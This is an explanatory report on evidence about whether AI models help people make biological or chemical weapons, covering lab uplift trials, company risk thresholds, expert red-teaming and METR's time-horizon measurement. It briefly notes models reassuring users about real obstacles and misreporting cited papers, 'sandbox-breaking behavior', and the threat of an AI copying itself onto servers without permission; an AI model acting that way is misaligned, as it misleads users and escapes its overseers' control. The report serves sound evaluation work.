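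A trial can find no significant difference even when AI gives uplift. Suppose someone initially thinks AI is equally likely to double the odds of success or to make no difference. The chance of a non-significant result is 64% in the first case and about 95% in the second, so such a result would lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. The actual counts are more informative than the lack of significance alone. Four successes against five would lower the probability to about 30%.

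### What the trial does rule out

The interval around the main result runs from a risk ratio of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The data are hard to reconcile with a fivefold or tenfold gain for similar novices working on these tasks with these models for eight weeks.

The trial refuted the absolute gains that the planners and forecasters had expected, but not the relative gains. The planners had expected AI to raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 percentage points, and the forecasters had expected a rise from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 points. Both gains are outside the trial's interval for the difference in success rates, which runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. The corresponding risk ratios, 2.15 for the planners and 2.25 for the forecasters,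 are inside the interval for the risk ratio.

METR (2026) reports that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. METR tests AI systems, and one of its researchers helped run the trial. Lowering the estimates was reasonable, since the trial found that few novices succeed with or without AI. But the same data don't rule out that AI can double a small chance of success.

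### Signs of help along the way

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates the effect of AI on each task but assumes that the effects are related, so an uncertain estimate for one task moves towards the average of the others. It also allows for some participants being better than others across all tasks. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in that interval and an 86% chance that AI helps at all.

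The main result happens to have the same upper limit, 2.62, but it concerns completing all three core tasks in this trial, whereas the combined analysis concerns a single new task. The researchers chose the combined analysis after they knew that success rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. Still, it uses much more of the data, and several versions of the model gave similar overall estimates.

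The researchers also divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them and behind only at the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary divides the work into 17 steps, with the AI group ahead at 16.) Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has completed the first four, so a few extra people starting a task can put one group ahead at every step of it. The result therefore can't be treated like 22 independent coin flips, where the chance of 21 or more heads would be about one in 180,000. An analysis that counts only the furthest step each person reached in each task put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

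Getting further in eight weeks could matter to someone with more time, since a person one step from the end may finish a month later. But AI may mostly make it easier to begin, and its users may then get stuck at the same difficult steps as people without it. The trial was too short to distinguish between these possibilities.

### Bad advice or a lack of skill?

The cloning result was odd because part of the task is done on a computer, where a language model should be especially useful. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to identify which of 17 pieces of DNA would fit together into two target plasmids and choose a method of joining them. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups were about equally likely to request the right materials.

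*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the records for SecureBio and RAND. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for cloning, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. On those figures, only 12 of the 56 people with the right materials (21%) made both plasmids, which suggests that most failed because they lacked practical skill.

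The laboratory notebooks show that many people requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at each person's last attempt and found that 27 had used the wrong pieces, including the four whose requests the original analysis had already counted as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The remaining 29 had pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. So of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were using a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were.

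The 41% figure probably overestimates how well the other 31 would have done with a correct plan. People who worked out the right combination may have been more careful or more capable, and so better at the bench too. Looking only at the last attempt also tends to raise the figure. Someone who used the right combination, failed because of poor technique and then switched to a wrong one would count as having a bad plan, while everyone who succeeded remains among the 29. But people who found the right combination late had little time to practise, which would lower the figure. Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate may be "as high as" 41%, since they can't know who else would have failed at the bench.

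A rough calculation suggests that correct advice from the model could have produced a substantial gain or almost none. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% in the internet group. At the original rate of 21%, there would have been only 13 successes. The true figure probably lies between 13 and 25.

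Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. Putting the old questions to a new model can show whether its advice has improved on a decision that mattered, but not what the participants would have done with that advice. A different first answer would have led to different follow-up questions, and some people would have ignored or misunderstood it. Even those who followed it would have had to do the laboratory work. The researchers also picked the task of selecting DNA pieces partly because they expected models to be good at it, so an improvement there may not extend to problems with living cells.

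Newer models still have trouble with other kinds of laboratory planning. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments, and asked nine models to make suitable changes. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even the best of ten attempts left room for improvement. No people took part, so the scores measure the quality of the models' advice, not what a novice could do with it.

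### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How much better advice would help depends on how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a dangerous agent is not as simple as putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, people can't learn from a textbook alone how to diagnose and fix a delicate experiment that has failed. On this view, a novice would still usually fail even if an AI system filled every gap in their factual knowledge.

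Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Some of what people call tacit is muscle memory. Some is expert judgment that someone could write down but usually hasn't, and some exists only in the way a team works together. They estimate how long each skill takes to learn:

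| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so the difficulty of acquiring expert judgment offers little protection. As evidence that basic skills are common, they cite the about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American universities awarded in 2022, and the about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, who enter a competition to engineer biological systems. They add that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

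These examples show that many people can learn laboratory work, but students usually have teachers and can ask someone when they get stuck. A person working in secret may have no teacher and no one to ask. The Active Site trial is better evidence here because its participants had no teacher. Without AI, 78% of them met the standard for pipetting, though the typical successful participant needed eight attempts. Also without AI, 55.3% kept human cells alive through three rounds of growth. Hong and colleagues describe this cell culture figure as much higher than expected, although their planning simulations had assumed 53%. The time estimates by Jia and colleagues look about right, at least for manual skills.

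The trial also supports the other side, because reading the right instructions was plainly not enough. Only 12% of the internet group and 18% of the AI group produced enough virus, even though Active Site had given them the plasmids. In the cloning task, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, despite having a fully equipped laboratory and 156 hours in it. A shortage of time could explain some of the failures.

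In the trial, AI's largest gain in percentage points was in cell culture, which depends on sterile handling and on judging the health of cells by eye. AI gave no gain in cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in analysing DNA sequences. These results give little support to the idea that AI helps with facts but is useless for practical skill. AI probably helped more with cell culture because participants could easily get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, while the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for cloning. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so some manual skills may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

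The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the easiest dangerous project requires. If it needs only skills from the top rows of the table, the trial suggests that a good share of novices could learn them in a couple of months, with or without AI. If it requires diagnosing unfamiliar failures, the trial provides no evidence that novices could do that. Researchers can't ethically settle this by having people attempt the dangerous version, so they have to rely on expert judgment about how closely the harmless tasks match it.

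### The pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller trial shows what researchers can learn by watching people work. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Over three days, each had to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who failed could try once more.

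On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had finished, and chemical analysis confirmed proinsulin in three samples from the AI group and two from the group without AI. With five people in each group, only a gap of at least four people could have reached the 5% significance level. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups. The result is consistent with AI making people faster, making no difference, or having some other effect.

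Romero-Severson and colleagues accept this and argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for a single significance test to be worth much, and they recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage. When they watched volunteers use an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, they noticed that it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. They suggest that companies could limit misuse by having models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment, though honest students would lose that help too.

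Describing what participants did can explain how an AI system helps or misleads people, but a study with too few participants can't show that the system caused a difference in success. The Active Site trial benefited from both a large comparison group and full records. Rodriguez and colleagues found the problem with the DNA pieces only because participants had kept notebooks and Active Site had saved their conversations with the models.

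The two trials also had opposite problems with difficulty. At Los Alamos, most of the comparison group eventually finished, which left little room for AI to improve the result. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI. But if a task is too hard even with AI, both groups fail and the trial can't detect smaller benefits. Active Site's core tasks came close to this. Researchers can protect against both problems by running a larger pilot first and by measuring progress at several stages as well as final success.

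### Testing a model's work without a novice

Researchers can also test in a laboratory whether something a model has produced works. This is a different experiment from an uplift trial, even if the uplift trial also takes place in a laboratory.

RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) examined whether AI agents could help someone get from a genetic sequence on a computer to physical DNA. Eight agents designed DNA segments, interacted with a machine that makes short pieces of DNA, and wrote laboratory protocols. Their performance varied, but every agent produced biologically coherent designs in some attempts. A coherent design can still fail when someone tries to build it, so making the DNA and checking it is a stronger test. Scripts written by o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, have passed such a test. In three experiments, a laboratory robot running the scripts assembled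 DNA with the expected sequences.

A successful bench test shows that the model can produce a working design, but it doesn't measure uplift, because no one has tried the same job without the model. If 80% of the model's designs work, the model hardly helps novices who would get a working design 75% of the time with ordinary design software, but it removes a serious obstacle for novices who would get one only 5% of the time.

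Testing the model's output with skilled testers can also show what the model offers to someone who uses it well. The result of an uplift trial depends on both the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it, as METR points out. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of sick cells might have helped them get useful advice. Heavier users did not do clearly better at cell culture, but people who were struggling may also have asked more questions. If the model's designs keep failing in bench tests despite a serious effort to get good ones, that is evidence against one route by which it could help an attacker.

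The UK AI Security Institute has also tested models' written protocols, and according to the Hindustan Times, it reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from pieces of genetic material. This is evidence about the instructions. Much can still go wrong after that, as it did for the Active Site participants who had a workable plan and still failed. Hong and colleagues also cite the institute's work among the few earlier studies in which people did hands-on laboratory tasks, and describe those studies as small, with ten people or fewer, or short.

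### Waiting for a newer trial

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The Active Site participants mostly used models released before the end of June 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to them on day 28 of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because models, software and users' skill were all likely to improve. A developer that cites the trial as evidence that its current model is safe is relying on results from people who used much older models.

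The delay comes more from organising and running the trial than from paying for it. The trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and companies released four new frontier models while the participants were still in the laboratory. The hardest part is finding staff who can organise such a study. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, compared with an estimated $400,000 for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is fairly cheap.

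METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, separately from any company's release schedule, and using the results to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each new model. Companies could tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial found a problem. This would not work for open-weight models, or where even a few months of exposure would be too dangerous. Other trials, such as one on whether AI helps a team of experts create a novel weapon, will be harder to design because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

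Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could do some of this work. The government set it up in autumn 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

A repeat of the Active Site trial would start with a realistic estimate of how often novices succeed without AI, which the first trial lacked. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would now be easier to interpret. If newer models raised the success rate on the core tasks from 6.6% to 21.6%, a trial of the same size would have about an 85% chance of detecting the gain. If they only doubled the odds of success, the trial would still probably miss the effect.

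## How biological and chemical risk determinations are made

A developer deciding whether a model has reached a threshold for biological or chemical weapons usually has knowledge tests that every strong model passes, some small exercises with people, and the opinions of a few specialists. It rarely has a trial that settles the question, so the decision depends heavily on how it has worded the threshold and how it handles unclear evidence.

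### How the companies word their thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, and its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives their current wording. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and deploy them.

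A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing novel weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a well-funded team could use the model to do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, instead of having to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

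The table compares these thresholds with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
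| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing and deploying a novel weapon without a world-leading specialist |
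| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole process of making a biological threat with no person involved |

Anthropic and OpenAI define the lower threshold by the actor's training, while Google DeepMind defines it by the actor's resources. A model that helped only biologists with doctorates and no money could reach Google DeepMind's level without reaching CB-1 or High, because those biologists have much more than a basic background. At the upper level, OpenAI considers whether the model enables an expert to develop something new, and Anthropic considers whether it replaces an expert the team doesn't have. A model that made existing experts far more dangerous but could not replace one might therefore be Critical for OpenAI and still below CB-2.

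### The decisions so far

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 drew on the widest range of evidence. Anthropic ran its bioweapon-acquisition trial, automated tests of virology and laboratory knowledge, and red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities. It couldn't rule out uplift to people with basic backgrounds, so it applied the stricter safeguards. Similarly, in July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as High as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

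Anthropic has since treated its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities without claiming to have shown that they do. The Mythos 5.1 system card says that it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that Anthropic may spend less time on that question when the matching safeguards are already in place. This saves effort without making the public less protected. But readers can then learn little from the CB-1 label about how much a model helps novices, and the company has less reason to pay for a trial that would measure it.

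The upper threshold is harder to follow because Anthropic has reworded it. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that the company added a threshold in March 2025 for substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a later wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic adopted the current wording on 26 May 2026 and called the change a clarification.

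Two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and judged it below CB-2. In the system card, *Claude Fable 5*, the company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. If the threshold had been whether a model could significantly help expert-backed teams, that statement would have been hard to reconcile with a finding that Mythos 5 had not crossed it.

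There is a good argument for the newer wording. If a weapons project fails mainly for lack of one rare skill, a model that saves time on everything else hardly changes its chance of success. But the wording changed just as the older version was about to matter, and as a result "below the threshold" meant something different for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 than for Mythos 5.

| Date | Model | Decision | Main published evidence |
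|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Uplift to people with basic backgrounds not ruled out | Desk trial, automated tests, expert opinion |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | Mainly automated tests |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below the threshold for state programmes | Desk trial, automated tests, expert opinion |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Automated tests, expert opinion |
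| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Automated tests |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Automated tests, expert opinion |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not CB-2 | Expert opinion, comparison with an earlier model |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not CB-2 | Expert opinion |

Trials with a comparison group have become less prominent as the decisions have become harder. Anthropic still ran two uplift trials on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, along with red-teaming and automated tests. For Mythos 5.1, it reported exercises with people, but none had a group working without the model. Anthropic's policy allows it to skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, and all the biological results it published for Opus 5 came from automated tests.

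Later decisions also rely on comparisons with Mythos 5. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 only modestly more capable, with the same main weaknesses. This reasoning is only as reliable as the original judgment about Mythos 5, which Anthropic found very unclear.

In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattack. Because that finding was only about cyberattack, it isn't evidence that Astra can help anyone develop a novel pathogen.

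### Automated tests of expert work

A test for CB-2 should compare the model with scarce specialists. Anthropic's closest automated test uses data from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed laboratory measurement. It must predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones to score as high as possible. The data are unpublished, so a model can't have learned the answers in training.

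Dyno has given the same task to 57 people since 2018, all among the strongest American candidates for jobs that combine machine learning and biology. The prediction half is graded by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the sequences in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is no better than random. The design half is graded by the true score of the best sequence proposed. Anthropic considers a result notable if the average of the model's eight attempts beats three-quarters of the people, and sets a second threshold at the best person's score.

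Mythos 5.1 passed the first mark on both halves. Its predictions also beat the 90th percentile, which only about six of the 57 people exceeded, and one of its eight attempts beat all 57. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in the American labour market on this kind of task.

The result is impressive, but it comes from a task of two or three hours with a clear numerical goal. The comparison was with job candidates, while CB-2 concerns a handful of world-leading specialists whose value may lie in deciding what to try over many months. Anthropic describes the skill as necessary but not sufficient.

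Dyno's second test concerns a harmless virus that doctors use to carry genes into cells. The model gets 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell and estimates the probability that each will assemble properly. The score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen working variant a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that fails, so guessing scores 50%. Using only its own knowledge, Mythos 5.1 beat a simple application of ESM-2, a public AI model trained on protein sequences. No people have taken this test, so it can't show whether the model performs like a specialist.

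Mythos 5.1 also passed most of the automated tests for CB-1. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, for which Anthropic's threshold was 0.80, and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Small differences in scores mean little. On the VCT, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 with the old version of the testing software, but lost by 0.55 to 0.59 with the updated version. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades suppliers' screening, because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work.

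### Why the experts' opinions decided the matter

The conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2 came from people who had worked with the model, and the automated tests gave little support for it. Specialists in biology and chemical defence used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's).

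The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the top rating. This fits the CB-2 conclusion, because a 4 describes almost exactly what the threshold requires.

The small number of experts limits what these ratings can prove. If none of three chemists gives a 4, the share of similar chemists who would give one could be as high as 63%, using the usual 95% limit. The spread from 0 to expert level also suggests that ratings depend on the scenario, the rater's standards and how well the rater uses the model. Averaging the chemists' scores cannot resolve their disagreement.

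The experts' account of how the model fails is more useful than the ratings. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design whatever the prompt. It accepted the user's framing of a problem, so a poorly framed question got a poor answer. It made optimistic plans and reassured users about real obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses, and it occasionally misreported the conclusions of papers it had cited correctly. People who knew enough to question the model caught more of these errors, while others went on to rely on them.

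A model with these faults is a poor replacement for a specialist, because the team would need a specialist to supervise it. But the reviewers used an earlier version with its refusals removed, and Anthropic suspects that the faults were somewhat worse in that version. Anthropic saw similar faults in the final model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence.

One exercise suggested the opposite. Frontier Design Group, an outside contractor, paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to work out how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

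Frontier Design Group and Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This is some evidence for the kind of substitution that CB-2 describes, but all five teams had the model, so the exercise could not show how large the gap between generalists and specialists would have been without it. Five teams were also too few to detect a difference reliably. Even first and second place for the two specialist teams would not have been significant at the usual 5% level, because that result would occur by chance one time in ten.

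### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

Reviewers outside Anthropic examined the published evidence and agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not reach CB-2. They objected to how much the decision depended on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers urged Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop new automated tests, because exercises with people are slow and may not keep up with more capable models.

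They also suspected that Anthropic had not drawn out the model's best performance on the RNA task. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, and the reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources. Anthropic's own results give this some support. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from, though the earlier attempts may explain as much of the gain as the larger budget does. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 even though its RNA scores were already high, so higher scores might not have changed the decision.

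The most serious criticism was that no independent body had checked the conclusion. Frontier Design Group ran one exercise but did not judge whether all the evidence, including unpublished data, supported the decision. The reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see the unpublished data and publish a verdict, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request such reviews of Risk Reports. These reports periodically cover all of Anthropic's models, while decisions on new models appear in system cards.

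Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These tests are welcome, but they don't amount to an independent judgment on CB-2.

### The newest decision

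For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic relied on two more exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. According to passages quoted by thezvi, 13 of 16 participants in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but still poor at judging novelty and weighing technical details.

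The low feasibility scores are the best evidence for the decision. They would be stronger evidence if world-leading specialists had been scored on the same work in the same time, because a score of 3 is far below an expert score of 8 but close to an expert score of 4.

The graders' estimate of 15 working days without the model is harder to use. At eight hours a day, that is 7.5 times the length of the exercise, but nobody did the work without the model, so the estimate is a guess. Even an accurate figure would measure speed, while CB-2 concerns whether a team could manage without a specialist.

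Although thezvi accepts the decision, he describes the process as gathering data and then deciding by "vibes". He doubts it would give advance warning of a model that does cross the threshold. His concern is reasonable, because someone may find a way around the model's poor judgment, such as better prompts or software that checks its work, and the same few experts might not discover it in a short exercise.

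### Novices or trained people?

The CB-1 and High thresholds focus on people with basic training, and the largest laboratory trial also recruited novices. SecureBio has warned that this focus may miss the semi-experts who are most likely to succeed first. The choice of group affects which trials are worth funding and which users safeguards should cover.

The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them that a model that let any science graduate make a known weapon would greatly increase the number of potential attackers. There is also a case for studying trained people, who start with a much better chance of success and can tell when the model is wrong. Anthropic's red-teaming supports this second argument, since its STEM fellows needed their subject knowledge to frame questions that got useful answers from Mythos 5.1.

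Some invented numbers show how the two considerations combine. Suppose 1,000 novices would attempt an attack, and AI raises each one's chance of success from one in 100,000 to five in 100,000. The expected number of successes rises by 0.04. If ten trained people would also attempt it, and AI raises each one's chance from 2% to 4%, the expected number rises by another 0.2. The trained people add five times as much as the novices, even though AI only doubled their chance and multiplied the novices' by five. But if there were 100,000 novices, they would add twenty times as much as the trained people. Nobody knows how many people in either group would attempt an attack, so counting successes in a trial can't settle the dispute.

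Misuse cases show that trained people belong in the threat model. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Such cases don't prove that the scientists meant to build a weapon or that Claude's help would have been decisive. Claude Fable, the widely available version of Anthropic's strongest model, blocks most biology research tasks, but scientists can apply for Mythos, which has looser filters. If trained people are the main danger, vetting applicants is at least as important as the filters that stop novices.

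Anthropic's two thresholds also leave a gap between someone with a basic background and a well-funded team that lacks only a world-class specialist. A capable biologist working alone, or with two colleagues, fits neither description. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes further levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. Anthropic has already restricted Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 more tightly than weaker models, while judging both to be below CB-2. Defined levels would let outsiders predict when it will tighten restrictions again.

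A trial with graduate-level biologists would be the most useful addition. About one in twenty novices completed Active Site's core tasks. A larger share of biologists would finish, so a trial of the same size could detect a smaller relative gain. It could also measure whether training helps people reject bad advice, which the red-teaming suggests but cannot quantify.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

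Public evidence for the chemical part of CB-1 and CB-2 is much weaker than for the biological part. All of the automated tests that Anthropic reported under these thresholds for Mythos 5.1 were biological. The published chemical evidence consisted mainly of the three experts' conflicting ratings. Mythos 5.1 also did well on a general test of organic chemistry, but that test measures useful scientific skill, and a chemist also needs materials, equipment and protection from poisoning. The public evidence therefore supports treating the models as potentially dangerous in chemistry, but it provides almost no basis for estimating how much they help.

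Even less evidence is public for radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's two thresholds do not cover them, and the Mythos 5.1 system card has no section on them. OpenAI keeps both on its secondary list, while Google DeepMind includes them in the same threshold as biological and chemical weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has worked with Anthropic to assess its models, but governments keep detailed results secret because a public test could reveal sensitive knowledge.

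Nuclear material is hard to obtain, which is a reason to worry less about AI help with nuclear weapons, since better design advice adds little if the attacker can't get the material. This is less reassuring for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, because hospitals and industry use such material. Neither argument is a test result, and a finding of "below CB-2" doesn't show that a model is safe in these areas. The lack of published tests also doesn't show that nobody has checked.

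Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is unlikely to fill these gaps soon. In *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the Cabinet Office says the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, but announces no trials of whether AI models help attackers. If the lab ran such trials later, it would be judging companies that supply much of its support, since OpenAI and Anthropic are providing computing power, model credits and technical help.

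The UK AI Security Institute is the more likely tester. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that it is to receive another £120 million, partly for testing AI models. As a government body, it could examine classified evidence that companies and independent researchers can't see, though the public would have to rely on its summary.

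## Timed agent tasks: how time horizons are measured and what they show

A person would still have to do the laboratory work to make a biological weapon, but an AI system could carry out some other harms by itself, such as copying itself onto servers without permission, if it can finish long computer jobs without help. Evaluators test this by running the model as an agent, which means giving it tools and a task and letting it take one action after another until it finishes or uses up its budget. To compare very different tasks, METR rates each one by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in that human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calls METR's graph of these horizons the most famous chart in AI.

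### From human hours to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. For example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes 3 seconds, and fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Modifying a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes 8 hours. A computer scores every task.

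The researchers then timed software engineers and other professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. These people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no human attempts at them.

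The model then attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs, and METR now uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and tasks scored on a sliding scale have a pass mark at roughly human performance. According to METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose the agent software and fix spurious failures on a separate set of tasks. After the main runs, they look for cheating and check that the model had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

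The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. Its formula is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the formula uses base-2 logarithms of task length, β is the drop in the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), each time the task length doubles. β averaged roughly 0.6 on METR's original tasks.

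Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.386 (ln 4), so the task must be 1.386 ÷ 0.6, or 2.31, doublings shorter than an hour. That is about a fifth as long, which puts the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. The same curve gives the model a 35% chance on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour one.

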